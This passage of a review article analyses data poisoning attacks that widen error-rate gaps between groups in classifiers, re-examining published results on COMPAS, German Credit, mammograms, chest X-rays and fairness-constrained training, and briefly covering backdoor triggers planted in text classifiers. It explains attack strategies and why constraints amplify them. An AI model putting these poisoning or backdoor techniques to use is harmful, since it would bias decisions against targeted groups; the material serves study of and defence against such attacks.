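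A simple model shows how much this reduces accuracy. It has two groups of equal size, each half positive. Each person has one score, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and a mean of +1 for positives and −1 for negatives. A score of x is e²ˣ times as likely for a positive as for a negative, so the most accurate cut-off for a group with a share p of positives is −½ ln(p/(1 − p)). On clean data, p is one half and the cut-off is zero. Poisoning raises p in group A's training records and lowers it by the same amount in group B's, but leaves the clean test set unchanged.

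| Share of positives in training data (A, B) | TPR (A, B) | FPR (A, B) | Equalized odds difference | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.84, 0.84 | 0.16, 0.16 | 0 | 84% |
| 0.7, 0.3 | 0.92, 0.72 | 0.28, 0.08 | 0.20 | 82% |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.98, 0.46 | 0.54, 0.02 | 0.52 | 72% |
| Close to 1, close to 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | 50% |

The first 0.20 of the difference lowers accuracy by only two points. The labels that change first belong to people close to the cut-off, where the classifier was almost guessing, so new correct labels nearly offset the new mistakes in each group. Moving the cut-off further changes the labels of people whose scores clearly supported their original labels, and the next 0.32 lowers accuracy by ten points. An attacker can therefore expect to create a moderate difference with little loss of accuracy, but not an extreme one. An attack on a small group is an exception,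 because that group's errors have little effect on overall accuracy.

An attacker would need two false records for every three clean ones to produce the second row if the false records had typical scores for their labels. Records whose features contradict their labels have more effect. The model also assumes that the classifier uses each person's group as an input. If it doesn't, the boundary can move differently for each group only if the other features help predict group.

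### The first attack, in 2020

*Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness* (Solans, Biggio and Castillo, 2020) describes the earliest attack on group fairness that Mehrabi and colleagues knew of. The attacker adds records with false labels and adjusts their features within the range of values in the real data. In the "white-box" version, the attacker knows the model and its training data. In the "black-box" version, the attacker has only similar data and works on a substitute model. In both versions, the attacker aims to widen the gap in positive predictions between groups, so any effect on error rates is a by-product.

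They measured that effect with the signed average odds difference, but they described it incorrectly. The printed formula subtracts the unprivileged group's rates from the privileged group's, so an attack that favours the privileged group would push the value towards +1, yet the text calls −1 the most unfair value. Their demographic parity formula subtracts the privileged group's rate from the unprivileged group's, so −1 is correct for that measure. They probably calculated both measures in this second order, as AIF360 does, and misprinted the first formula.

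Their synthetic datasets each had 2,000 people, with 400 held out for testing, and differed in how far apart the two groups' features lay. Averaged over ten runs, both versions of the attack increased the disparities in every dataset and had a moderate effect on accuracy. The effect on fairness was larger where the groups lay further apart. The privileged group's FPR rose, as the simple model predicts. They report that the unprivileged group's false negative rate fell, but their explanation in brackets describes a rise. If the rate did fall, the TPR gap moved in the opposite direction to the FPR gap, and the two changes partly cancelled out in the signed average.

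On COMPAS, with 6,167 people, the attacks again increased unfairness more than they reduced accuracy. The black-box version became erratic once the poisoned records exceeded about 20%, and accuracy sometimes fell far enough for a developer to notice. Solans and colleagues also ran an existing attack designed only to make logistic regression less accurate, and it harmed fairness much less. Shifting predictions for the two groups in opposite directions does not help such an attack reduce accuracy, so its errors tend to be spread over both groups.

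They then tested whether poisoned records made for logistic regression would also work on five other kinds of classifier. The records had a strong effect on naive Bayes and two support vector machines, and a weaker one on decision trees and random forests. An attacker therefore doesn't need to know which model the victim uses, although the damage depends on the model. The paper reports all these results only in graphs and leaves out the graph of separate error rates for COMPAS, so readers can't tell how large the TPR and FPR gaps became.

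A recent attempt to repeat the attack found a much smaller effect. Ruiz Guinazu (2026), in *Robustness of Fairness-Constrained Classification under Data Poisoning Attacks*, ran it on five datasets, including COMPAS and German Credit, with poisoning ratios of 1%, 5% and 15%. The attack had no statistically significant effect on the accuracy or demographic parity gap of ordinary logistic regression. The thesis did not examine higher ratios because accuracy collapsed in preliminary trials.

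This null result is only weak evidence that the attack had no effect. The thesis describes using a Wilcoxon signed-rank test to compare results across five different divisions of the data (folds). With five pairs of results, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.0625, so the test could never reach the usual 5% level on a single dataset. Ruiz Guinazu nevertheless concludes that logistic regression is vulnerable only when developers impose a fairness constraint on it. Later results with more poisoned records contradict this, but the thesis suggests that small doses of this particular attack may do little.

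### Attacks on the TPR gap, and three attempts to repeat them

Mehrabi and colleagues tested two further attacks on German Credit, COMPAS and a drug-use survey used to predict whether someone has ever taken cocaine. Sex was the sensitive attribute in all three. In the "influence" attack, the attacker adjusts false records to increase a weighted mix of unfairness and prediction error. In the "anchoring" attack, the attacker places false records close to real ones from the same group, with the opposite label. The false records also had to pass a filter for unusual data, which a careful developer might use.

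Their results agreed with the earlier comparison that an attack aimed only at accuracy greatly damaged accuracy but did little harm to fairness. The influence attack harmed fairness the most, and giving unfairness more weight increased that harm, clearly when there were as many poisoned records as clean ones but only slightly at a poisoning ratio of 0.1. The anchoring attack usually did less damage to accuracy. It also harmed fairness more than the 2020 attack in most comparisons, but Mehrabi and colleagues did not test the original version of that attack. They combined its objective with the optimization method of an accuracy attack by Koh and colleagues.

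Mehrabi and colleagues measured only the TPR gap, not the FPR gap. This would make no difference in the simple model, where both gaps grow equally fast, but real groups are seldom so symmetrical. The influence attack, as printed, also uses the test set to shape the poisoned records. It is therefore tailored to the same people they used to measure its success, and it might do less harm to new people. They too published their results as graphs.

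Three teams tried to repeat the study:

- Tafuro, Lombardo and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks*, could not reproduce the results from the paper alone and had difficulty even with the original code. After rewriting parts of it and making many assumptions, they supported three of the five main claims. Changing the rule for when to stop the attack changed how well it worked.
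- Nalmpantis, Panagiotopoulos and colleagues, in *[Re] Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks*, found that both attacks harmed fairness more than other leading attacks, and listed the details missing from the paper. They also reversed the influence attack so that the added records reduced bias instead.
- Kirca, Hamerslag and colleagues (2022), in *[¬Re] Reproducibility Study of ’Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks’*, published under a label with the logical sign for "not", which the journal *ReScience C* uses for replications that fail.

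The existence of an effect is therefore better supported than its size, which depends on details that the original paper does not give.

### Chan and Tong's twelve comparisons

Chan and Tong reported the changes as numbers and used the larger of the absolute TPR and FPR gaps, so their study is much easier to check. They applied their own attack and the anchoring attack to the same three datasets, again with sex as the sensitive attribute. Their classifiers were naive Bayes, logistic regression, decision trees and k-nearest neighbours, which gives each person the most common label among the most similar people in the training data.

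The attacker can see the training data and adds records labelled according to group, positive for the "advantaged" group and negative for the other. The attacker uses a surrogate model to choose which records to add. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, enough of these records will make a naive Bayes classifier label everyone in one group positive and everyone in the other negative. Naive Bayes multiplies the evidence from each feature as if the features were independent. As the number of poisoned records grows, the evidence from group membership grows without limit, while the evidence from every other feature shrinks to zero. The theorem doesn't give the number of records needed.

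The table shows the changes when there were as many poisoned records as clean ones. The comparison is with the version of the anchoring attack that chooses its target records at random and keeps the candidate dataset with the greatest unfairness.

| Dataset and classifier | Chan and Tong: change in difference | Chan and Tong: change in accuracy | Anchoring: change in difference | Anchoring: change in accuracy |
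|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit, naive Bayes | +0.453 | −0.410 | +0.306 | −0.065 |
| German Credit, logistic regression | +0.828 | −0.235 | +0.370 | −0.065 |
| German Credit, decision tree | +0.765 | −0.215 | +0.214 | −0.100 |
| German Credit, nearest neighbours | +0.324 | −0.185 | −0.010 | −0.015 |
| Drug use, naive Bayes | +0.825 | −0.405 | +0.419 | −0.112 |
| Drug use, logistic regression | +0.834 | −0.244 | +0.439 | −0.145 |
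| Drug use, decision tree | +0.729 | −0.205 | +0.113 | −0.132 |
| Drug use, nearest neighbours | +0.749 | −0.249 | +0.082 | −0.070 |
| COMPAS, naive Bayes | +0.775 | −0.419 | +0.373 | −0.065 |
| COMPAS, logistic regression | +0.770 | −0.281 | +0.665 | −0.134 |
| COMPAS, decision tree | +0.775 | −0.306 | −0.036 | −0.017 |
| COMPAS, nearest neighbours | +0.159 | −0.044 | +0.053 | −0.055 |

The new attack raised the equalized odds difference in all twelve settings, and to its maximum of 1 in four of them. The anchoring attack also raised it for logistic regression in all three datasets, which gives some independent support to Mehrabi and colleagues' results. Either the anchoring attack affects more than the TPR gap, or its effect on that gap alone was large enough to raise the equalized odds difference.

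### The cost in accuracy

Chan and Tong's attack doubled the size of the training set and lowered accuracy by between 18.5 and 41.9 percentage points in eleven of the twelve settings in the table. A bank that saw such a drop would look for the cause whether or not it monitored fairness. These results contradict Chan and Tong's statements that the attack has "minimal impact on accuracy" and, in their abstract, that it adds a small fraction of records, though they acknowledge when discussing the table that it generally reduces accuracy the most. On COMPAS with logistic regression, their attack raised the difference by 0.105 more than the anchoring attack did, and reduced accuracy by more than twice as much.

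Some of the losses are hard to explain because they are so large. With the group sizes and base rates that Chan and Tong list for COMPAS, a classifier that labelled everyone in one group positive and everyone in the other negative would still classify 51% of people correctly. For naive Bayes to end there after losing 41.9 points, it would have had to start at 93%. The COMPAS score itself is correct for 64% of black defendants and 67% of white defendants. Either the poisoned classifier was less accurate than one that labels people purely by group, or the listed changes aren't simple differences in accuracy.

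The graphs also cover smaller amounts of poison, and the new attack was generally stronger than the older ones at those amounts too. These results matter more in practice than those in the table, because an attacker who has to stay hidden would be limited to smaller amounts.

### Cases where poisoning narrowed the gap

The anchoring attack can also choose its targets by how many similar records surround them. Chan and Tong report 36 distinct results for the anchoring attack, counting this version and two ways of selecting the final dataset for the random version. The equalized odds difference fell in ten of them. Eight of the ten involved decision trees or nearest neighbours, and the largest fall was 0.144, for nearest neighbours on German Credit. Chan and Tong left results out of the comparison if the demographic parity gap also fell.

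Two mechanisms could produce such falls. Decision trees and nearest neighbours can fit a small cluster of false records locally, so the rest of the boundary hardly moves. An absolute measure will also fall if the attack works in the opposite direction to an existing gap. For example, if the clean classifier's TPR was 0.10 higher in group B, an attack that raised group A's TPR by 0.10 relative to group B's would bring the TPR gap to zero.

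Which group an attack favours also depends on how the researchers define the labels. In Chan and Tong's German Credit data, 30% of people are positive, which matches the share of bad risks in the dataset. If positive means bad risk, the "advantaged" group, defined as the one with more positives, is the one with more bad borrowers. Swapping the labels exchanges the TPR and FPR gaps, so the larger of the two stays the same, but it reverses the meaning of "advantaged".

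### How many people the results rest on

Chan and Tong list 800 people for German Credit. The full dataset has 1,000, so these are the 80% used for training, and 200 remain for testing. Their COMPAS figure of 5,771 is likewise 80% of the 7,214 people in ProPublica's two-year file. If the test sets had the same make-up as the training sets, the smallest cells in the test sets were as follows.

| Dataset | Smallest cell in the test set | Standard error of a rate of 0.70 or 0.30 in that cell |
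|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 23 positives in the smaller group | 0.10 |
| Drug use | 68 negatives in the "advantaged" group | 0.06 |
| COMPAS | 95 negatives in the smaller group | 0.05 |

On German Credit, the other group has only about 37 positives, so the standard error of the TPR gap is about 0.12 and its 95% interval is roughly ±0.24. Even a classifier with a TPR of 0.70 and an FPR of 0.30 in both groups would show an average equalized odds difference of about 0.12 by chance.

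Changes can be estimated more precisely than levels because part of the sampling error cancels. Even so, each of the 23 positives makes up 0.043 of the group's TPR, so changed predictions for three or four people could account for the fall of 0.144. The small rises and falls on German Credit are therefore no evidence about which attacks work. Rises of 0.7 or 0.8 are far too large to be sampling error, even with only 23 positives.

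The exact sizes are less reliable, for two further reasons. Chan and Tong generated 100 candidate datasets for each attack and kept the one that scored best on held-out data. They describe only one split of the records, 80% for training and 20% for testing, so the held-out data may have been the test set. Choosing the best of 100 noisy results and reporting it on the same people would overstate the effect. The table also has no repeated runs or intervals, and retraining the same model can change the gap. The advantage of 0.105 over the anchoring attack on COMPAS, which amounts to about ten people if it arose in the smallest cell, could easily differ in another run.

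The classifiers also received the sensitive attribute as an input, which makes extreme gaps much easier to produce. A lender whose model leaves out sex would probably see a smaller effect, unless other features revealed the applicant's sex.

### Medical images

*Injecting Bias into Text Classification Models using Backdoor Attacks* (2024) describes the earlier attacks on equalized odds as attacks on tabular data, that is, tables of features such as age and income. It was one of several studies that moved to other kinds of data. An image classifier gets no column for group membership and has to infer it from the picture.

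The most complete error rates come from a study of accidental mislabelling. Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, trained neural networks to tell dense from less dense breast tissue on mammograms. They grouped the images by scanner maker, with 89% from Hologic, 8% from GE and 3% from Fujifilm. A network could identify the maker from the image almost perfectly. For one maker at a time, they relabelled 30% of the patients in the milder of the two dense categories as not dense. They then set the threshold to give an overall FPR of 10% on a separate validation set, whose labels were either clean or corrupted in the same way.

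The last column below is the equalized odds difference calculated from their rates, as the highest rate minus the lowest.

| Corrupted labels | Validation labels | TPR (Fujifilm, GE, Hologic) | FPR (Fujifilm, GE, Hologic) | Equalized odds difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Clean | 0.923, 0.914, 0.915 | 0.069, 0.170, 0.100 | 0.101 |
| Fujifilm | Clean | 0.750, 0.907, 0.914 | 0.013, 0.158, 0.106 | 0.164 |
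| GE | Clean | 0.941, 0.780, 0.914 | 0.092, 0.087, 0.103 | 0.161 |
| Hologic | Clean | 0.938, 0.943, 0.898 | 0.069, 0.228, 0.096 | 0.159 |
| Hologic | Corrupted | 0.844, 0.828, 0.518 | 0.015, 0.080, 0.012 | 0.326 |

False negative labels lowered both the TPR and the FPR of a small affected group, as a shift in the decision boundary would. When that group was GE, the FPR gap fell from 0.101 to 0.016 because GE images had started with the highest FPR. Anyone who checked only false positives would have seen an improvement. When the corrupted labels belonged to the largest group, Hologic, the result depended mainly on whether the validation labels were also corrupted. Hologic's TPR stayed at 0.898 with clean validation labels but fell to 0.518 with corrupted ones.

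Stanley and colleagues also divided the images at random into three groups that no network could tell apart, and corrupted the labels of one. With corrupted validation labels, the TPR fell from about 0.92 to 0.83 in all three groups, and the equalized odds difference stayed below 0.01. Corrupted data can therefore do considerable harm without creating a gap between groups. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) supports the same explanation with more training runs. In that study, researchers mislabelled 25% of one group's positives and, for each dataset and attribute, trained ten models on clean labels and ten on corrupted ones. The more easily a model could tell the groups apart, the more accuracy the affected group lost, while the other group was mostly unharmed.

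Deliberate attacks on medical images use similar false labels. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kulkarni, Chan and colleagues (2024) relabelled between 5% and 100% of one group's pneumonia X-rays as healthy, in both the training and the validation data. They measured the false negative rate (1 − TPR) for groups defined by sex and age. When they relabelled 75% of the women's positive images, the women's false negative rate rose significantly, but neither overall performance nor the women's AUROC, which measures how well the scores rank patients regardless of the threshold, changed significantly. The damage also carried over to two outside collections of X-rays.

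The classifier initially missed a smaller share of positive cases among patients under 20 than it did overall. Their false negative rate was still 0.04 below the overall rate when half of their positive images were relabelled, but 0.05 above it when three quarters were. An attacker could make the classifier look fairer by stopping near the point where the two rates are equal, which, as Kulkarni and colleagues point out, would leave no significant difference between the group and everyone else.

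Comparing the women's false negative rates before and after the attack revealed the damage, although the study calls such attacks undetectable. The difference in vulnerability between women and men was not robust, since women were more vulnerable with one type of network and less vulnerable with two others. The test set had only 50 images of patients over 80, too few to draw conclusions about that group. The study doesn't report false positive rates, so nobody can calculate the equalized odds difference from it.

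Zheng, Jacobs and colleagues (2025) report the largest gap in a medical study. In *Towards Fair Medical AI*, they predicted lung cancer from CT scans and flipped the labels of up to 100% of one sex. The TPR gap for cancer within a year rose close to 1. After they removed most of the information about sex from the data, the gap stayed at or below 0.046 when they flipped the men's labels.

Both figures are hard to interpret without accuracy under attack, which Zheng and colleagues don't report. Few people in a screening programme develop cancer within a year, so flipping all the men's labels marks nearly all men as cancer cases. The gap may therefore come from a classifier that flags most men and hardly any women. A check of accuracy would expose this. The small gap after processing may only mean that the damage affected both sexes equally, as it did in the random groups of mammograms. Several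 of the gaps they report on clean data are multiples of one ninth, a sign that at least one cell contained very few cancers.

### Text classifiers

Studies of text classifiers have instead used backdoor attacks. The attacker adds training texts that contain a trigger, such as an unusual phrase, and a false label, and the trained model gives that label whenever the trigger appears. *BadFair* (2024) reports that ordinary backdoors, which ignore group membership, have little effect on fairness. This matches the results of attacks on tabular data that target only accuracy. The *BadFair* attack therefore puts the trigger only into texts from the targeted group.

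Group error rates can fail to reveal a backdoor. If no text in the test set contains the trigger, each group's TPR and FPR can be nearly the same as they would be without the attack. The classifier can still treat one group much worse once the attacker starts using the trigger.

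## Poisoning classifiers that are trained to equalize error rates

Training for accuracy alone rarely gives groups equal error rates, so a developer who wants equalized odds usually has to enforce it. In experiments since 2020, attackers have used limits on the equalized odds difference to harm classifiers, although such limits might seem to protect against unfairness. The experiments enforce equalized odds either by adjusting a classifier after training or by imposing a limit during training.

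### Adjusting a finished classifier

Hardt and colleagues proposed a method called post-processing, which changes some of the trained classifier's predictions but not the classifier itself. Each group can be plotted as a point on a graph, with its FPR on the horizontal axis and its TPR on the vertical axis. In the 1,000-person example, group A is at (0.20, 0.80) and group B is at (0.10, 0.70).

A developer can move a group's point, (FPR, TPR), by changing some of the group's predictions at random. Changing positive predictions to negative moves the point in a straight line towards (0, 0), where everyone in the group gets a negative prediction. Changing negative predictions to positive moves it towards (1, 1), and reversing every prediction moves it to (1 − FPR, 1 − TPR). These three points and the original point are the corners of a four-sided shape containing every combination of rates the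 group can reach. Equalized odds requires both groups to be at the same point, so the developer must choose a point where the two groups' shapes overlap.

Finding the best common point is a linear program, a standard kind of problem that computers solve quickly. Its four unknowns are the chances of a final positive label for each combination of group and original prediction. If all mistakes in the example count equally, the best common point has an FPR of 2/11 (0.18) and a TPR of 8/11 (0.73). The developer reaches it by changing one in eleven of group A's positive predictions to negative and one in eleven of group B's negative predictions to positive, which lowers accuracy from 81.0% to 77.7%.

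If the classifier produces scores, the developer can set one or two thresholds for each group and decide at random for anyone who scores between two thresholds. This can treat similar people very differently. Small, Sokol and colleagues (2024), in *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds*, applied the method to American credit scores on a scale from 0 to 100. A white applicant with a score of 24.5 had no chance of a loan, while one with a score of 25 had a 50% chance. A white applicant with a score of 49.5 also had a 50% chance, although the applicant with 25 was 6.6 times as likely to default.

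Developers have to estimate each group's rates from the training data, so the adjusted rates are exactly equal only on those data.

### Training under a tolerance

Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, build the limit into training. Their reductions method replaces one difficult problem with a series of ordinary training runs in which mistakes about different people have different costs:

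1. Train a classifier with the same cost for every mistake.
2. Compare each group's TPR and FPR with the overall rates. Where a rate is outside the tolerance δ, change the cost of giving people in that cell a positive label.
3. Retrain with the new costs, and repeat until further changes bring almost no improvement.

The result is a randomized classifier that picks one of the trained classifiers at random for each decision. Unlike a post-processed classifier, it doesn't need a person's group as an input when it makes the decision.

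The cost changes depend on the sizes of the cells. With two groups, the changes for people with the same true label have to cancel out:

(people in A's cell) × (cost change in A) + (people in B's cell) × (cost change in B) = 0.

In the example, group A has 400 positives and group B has 50, so the cost for each positive in group B changes by eight times as much as in group A, and in the opposite direction. A small cell's rate matters as much as a large cell's, so each person in the small cell has more influence on the classifier.

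On the training data, the method keeps every group's rates within δ of the overall rates, apart from a small computational error. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a collection of summaries of bias mitigation methods, points out that two groups' rates can differ by up to 2δ, because they can lie on opposite sides of the overall rate.

For new data, Agarwal and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee, that the rates stay within the tolerance plus an error term. For most kinds of classifier, this error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of training records in the cell. The proof assumes that the training records are a random sample of the population on which the classifier will be used. In their tests on clean data, the reductions method greatly reduced the differences on held-out records, usually with little loss of accuracy. After post-processing, the remaining differences were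 statistically indistinguishable from zero.

### The COMPAS experiment

Chang and colleagues tested both methods on poisoned data, using logistic regression. They trained a preliminary model on the records of 5,278 black and white defendants from COMPAS. They then set aside the 40% of records it predicted worst, the "hard examples", because even a good classifier gets only 67% of the full dataset right. An ordinary classifier got about 94% of the remaining records right.

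They randomly split these easier records into about 2,111 for training, 528 for testing and 527 for the attacker's pool. They also added the hard examples to the pool. They repeated each experiment 100 times with new random splits.

The attacker knew the clean training data, the type of model and the constraint, but could add only records from the pool. These records kept their true labels in a sampling attack, while a labelling attack also let the attacker reverse labels. The main aim was to lower accuracy on the test set, so any wider gap in error rates between groups there was a side effect.

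Each attack chose records one at a time, favouring those on which the current model had the greatest loss (the measure of error it is trained to reduce). Most versions also favoured records that would widen the gap in the training data. Between choices, Algorithm 1 updated an approximation of the constrained classifier, and Algorithm 2 updated an ordinary classifier. When loss is its only criterion, Algorithm 2 is the same as an earlier attack on ordinary classifiers.

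The table gives the equalized odds difference on the test set at a poisoning ratio of 0.1, with accuracy in brackets.

| Records added | No constraint | Reductions, δ = 0.1 | Reductions, δ = 0.01 | Exact post-processing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.21 (93.7%) | 0.11 (94.0%) | 0.06 (93.5%) | 0.07 (87.4%) |
| Random | 0.19 (94.3%) | 0.08 (92.1%) | 0.11 (89.2%) | 0.13 (84.3%) |
| Random hard examples | 0.19 (94.2%) | 0.09 (91.5%) | 0.13 (88.2%) | 0.15 (83.7%) |
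| Sampling, Algorithm 2, loss only | 0.26 (87.6%) | 0.19 (81.5%) | 0.30 (78.0%) | 0.27 (70.8%) |
| Sampling, Algorithm 2, loss and gap | Not reported | 0.29 (80.6%) | 0.37 (73.1%) | 0.53 (71.6%) |
| Sampling, Algorithm 1 | Not reported | 0.12 (81.2%) | 0.21 (77.6%) | 0.25 (73.9%) |
| Labelling, Algorithm 2, loss and gap | Not reported | 0.28 (77.6%) | 0.39 (71.0%) | 0.55 (70.1%) |
| Labelling, Algorithm 1 | Not reported | 0.11 (80.1%) | 0.12 (76.6%) | 0.13 (70.5%) |

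Both methods worked on clean data. Much of the remaining difference of 0.06 or 0.07 is probably due to chance. The smallest cell in the test set had about 38 people, and a classifier whose true error rates were equal would show an average difference of about 0.04 on a test set of that size.

The strongest sampling attack raised the difference from 0.06 to 0.37 for δ = 0.01 and from 0.07 to 0.53 for exact post-processing. The difference under this attack grew as the constraint became stricter. The attacker didn't falsify any records, and being able to reverse labels as well added almost nothing to the damage.

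Chang and colleagues conclude that poisoning can make constrained classifiers more discriminatory than unconstrained ones, whose difference rose only from 0.21 to 0.26. This comparison is uneven because they attacked the unconstrained classifier with the loss-only version of the attack. When the loss-only version was used on every classifier, the difference was 0.26 without a constraint, 0.19 for δ = 0.1, 0.30 for δ = 0.01 and 0.27 for exact post-processing. The stricter constraints no longer helped, but the classifiers trained under them were not clearly worse than the unconstrained one. Attacks designed to widen the gap in unconstrained classifiers can also widen it by far more than 0.05, though Chan and Tong used ten times as many poisoned records. The experiment therefore shows that a constraint can fail badly under attack, but not that constrained classifiers are generally easier to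 make unfair.

The result for accuracy is firmer. The same loss-only records reduced accuracy by 6 percentage points for the unconstrained classifier, about 15 points for the classifier with δ = 0.01 and about 17 points for exact post-processing.

### Why the poison gathers in the smallest cell

The strongest attack chose mostly positives from the smaller racial group. The group's positives made up 7.2% of the clean training data, or about 152 people. A poisoning ratio of 0.1 adds 211 records. If all 211 are positives from this group, they make up 58% of the group's positives but only 9% of the poisoned training set.

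A worked example shows what happens next. Suppose a classifier finds 90% of the clean positives in both groups, wrongly labels 5% of the negatives positive, and misses all 211 poisoned positives. On clean data it satisfies equalized odds. On the training data, the smaller group's TPR is only

0.90 × 152 / (152 + 211) = 0.38,

which leaves a TPR gap of 0.52. (Chang and colleagues measured a difference of 0.54 for an unconstrained classifier on its poisoned training data.)

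Post-processing has to close this gap, and the way that loses the least accuracy is to leave the smaller group's predictions alone and lower the larger group's TPR to 0.38, which makes the difference on the training data zero. On clean data, however, the smaller group's TPR is still 0.90 while the larger group's is now 0.38. The adjustment therefore raises the difference on clean data from zero to 0.52 and reduces accuracy from 93% to 76%. These figures are close to the 0.53 and 72% in the experiment.

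Other observations fit this explanation. Most of the accuracy that the constrained classifiers lost was on the larger group. With exact post-processing, accuracy for the smaller group was almost the same as without a constraint. Ordinary classifiers got nearly all the poisoned records wrong, in effect ignoring them. Classifiers trained with δ = 0.01 got about 20% of them right at a poisoning ratio of 0.1 and almost 40% at a ratio of 0.2, but did worse on the clean records. Random hard examples did much less damage than the chosen records, so concentrating the records in one cell matters more than how hard they are to predict.

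*Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) describes a related risk: fairness methods can increase the influence of under-represented groups and so make them more vulnerable to attack. In the COMPAS experiment, the smaller group had the extra influence, but the larger group suffered most of the loss in accuracy.

A classifier that meets a fairness constraint on poisoned training data can still be unfair on clean data. Agarwal and colleagues' guarantee doesn't apply, because the poisoned training set is no longer a random sample of the population. A developer who checks only the training data will see a difference in error rates that is within the tolerance. *Breaking Fair Binary Classification with Optimal Flipping Attacks* (Jo, Sohn and Lee, 2022) describes an attack on equal opportunity that changes labels and group memberships until an unfair classifier looks perfectly fair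 on the training data.

### Mixed results on Adult

Chang and colleagues report the same patterns on the Adult dataset, with sex as the sensitive attribute, but the fairness figures are much less consistent. They removed the hardest 10% of the records, trained on about 15,385 records and ran each experiment 50 times. The table again gives the difference on the test set at a poisoning ratio of 0.1, with accuracy in brackets.

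| Records added | No constraint | Reductions, δ = 0.01 | Exact post-processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 (94.3%) | 0.04 (93.8%) | 0.03 (92.7%) |
| Random, labels reversed | 0.08 (93.3%) | 0.24 (89.2%) | 0.24 (88.2%) |
| Sampling, Algorithm 2, loss and gap | Not reported | 0.07 (92.2%) | 0.19 (90.1%) |
| Labelling, Algorithm 2, loss and gap | Not reported | 0.09 (80.9%) | 0.09 (81.1%) |
| Labelling, Algorithm 1 | Not reported | 0.23 (83.9%) | 0.34 (84.6%) |

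The most damaging sampling attack on COMPAS raised the difference for δ = 0.01 only from 0.04 to 0.07, partly because the attacker ran out of suitable records. The smallest cell was women with high incomes, and the pool contained only enough of them for a poisoning ratio of about 0.077. The attacker had to take the remaining records from other cells, and these did less harm or even weakened the attack.

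Adding random records with reversed labels raised the difference to 0.24, more than most of the planned attacks did, because the cells differ in size. At this ratio the attacker adds about 1,540 records. Roughly 420 of them are women with low incomes who are falsely labelled as having high incomes, while the clean training data contain only about 400 women with high incomes. About half of the records in that cell are therefore false, compared with about a fifth in the cell for men with high incomes. A constrained classifier then has to equalize two rates that the false labels have distorted to different degrees. Careless labelling could do similar damage without an attacker.

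By contrast, Algorithm 2 with reversed labels reduced accuracy by 13 points, to 81%, for δ = 0.01 but raised the difference only to 0.09. A classifier that labelled everyone negative would also get 81% accuracy on this dataset, and its difference would be zero.

### Attacks that lower accuracy without widening the gap

*Poisoning Attacks on Fair Machine Learning* (Van, Du and colleagues, 2021) lets the attacker set a weight, α, that determines how much each new record should increase prediction error (α = 1) or the gap between groups (α = 0). The attacker can select real records, records from a pool in which 15% of the labels have been flipped at random, or records with one altered feature.

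They used the same two datasets, kind of filtering and poisoning ratio of 0.1, but trained support vector machines instead of logistic regression. For comparison, they also ran several older attacks, including the influence attack by Koh and colleagues, which is designed only to reduce accuracy. The table shows part of their COMPAS results, averaged over five runs.

| Attack | Difference, δ = 0.05 | Accuracy, δ = 0.05 | Difference, exact post-processing | Accuracy, exact post-processing |
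|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.082 | 94.8% | 0.095 | 87.7% |
| Influence attack | 0.081 | 84.1% | 0.054 | 65.3% |
| Real records, α = 0 | 0.185 | 80.2% | 0.190 | 75.3% |
| Real records, α = 1 | 0.061 | 79.6% | 0.074 | 72.4% |
| Reversed labels, α = 1 | 0.039 | 78.8% | 0.097 | 72.2% |
| Altered features, α = 0 | 0.207 | 89.7% | 0.198 | 76.4% |
| Altered features, α = 0.8 | 0.077 | 77.3% | 0.096 | 69.6% |

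With reversed labels and α = 1, accuracy fell by 16 points for δ = 0.05, while the equalized odds difference fell by half. The influence attack lowered the post-processed classifier's accuracy by 22 points and its difference from 0.095 to 0.054. Someone who monitored only the difference would have thought both classifiers had improved. By contrast, the attack with altered features and α = 0 raised the difference by 0.125 and lowered accuracy by only 5 points.

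Accuracy can also fall well before the difference starts to rise. In another test with δ = 0.07 and α = 0.8, adding real records at a poisoning ratio of 0.05 reduced accuracy from 94.9% to 82.1%, while the difference went from 0.086 on clean data to 0.082.

Harm that affects every group about equally leaves the difference almost unchanged, as with the randomly grouped mammograms. A constraint can cause this by spreading the harm to groups that the attacker didn't target. The exact falls in the difference are uncertain. Van and colleagues don't report standard deviations, but in Chang and colleagues' experiment the difference on clean data typically varied by 0.04 to 0.06 between runs. An average of five such runs would have a standard error of about 0.02 or 0.03, so a fall of 0.04 could partly be chance. The losses of accuracy are much too large to be explained this way.

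Van and colleagues also attacked classifiers trained for demographic parity. For these classifiers, a stricter tolerance generally gave a smaller gap in positive predictions under attack, the opposite of the pattern for equalized odds in their attacks with real records or reversed labels. Group sizes probably explain this difference. Demographic parity compares whole groups instead of cells. The smaller group had about 840 clean training records, so 211 poisoned records would make up at most 20% of it, compared with 58% of the smallest cell.

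### Why the two studies' figures differ

Van and colleagues also reran the 2020 sampling attack and found a difference of 0.143 for δ = 0.05, compared with the earlier 0.37. Comparing the two sets of COMPAS results suggests an explanation other than a failure to reproduce the earlier result.

| Constraint | Chang, clean | Chang, Algorithm 1 | Chang, Algorithm 2 (loss and gap) | Van, clean | Van, rerun |
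|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| δ = 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.103 | 0.069 |
| δ = 0.05 | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | 0.082 | 0.143 |
| δ = 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.37 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Exact | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.095 | 0.156 |

Van and colleagues describe the earlier method using the formula for Algorithm 1 and don't mention Algorithm 2, so they probably reran Algorithm 1, the weaker version. In the original experiment with δ = 0.01, the difference was 0.37 with Algorithm 2 and 0.21 with Algorithm 1. That drop accounts for about 70% of the gap between 0.37 and 0.143.

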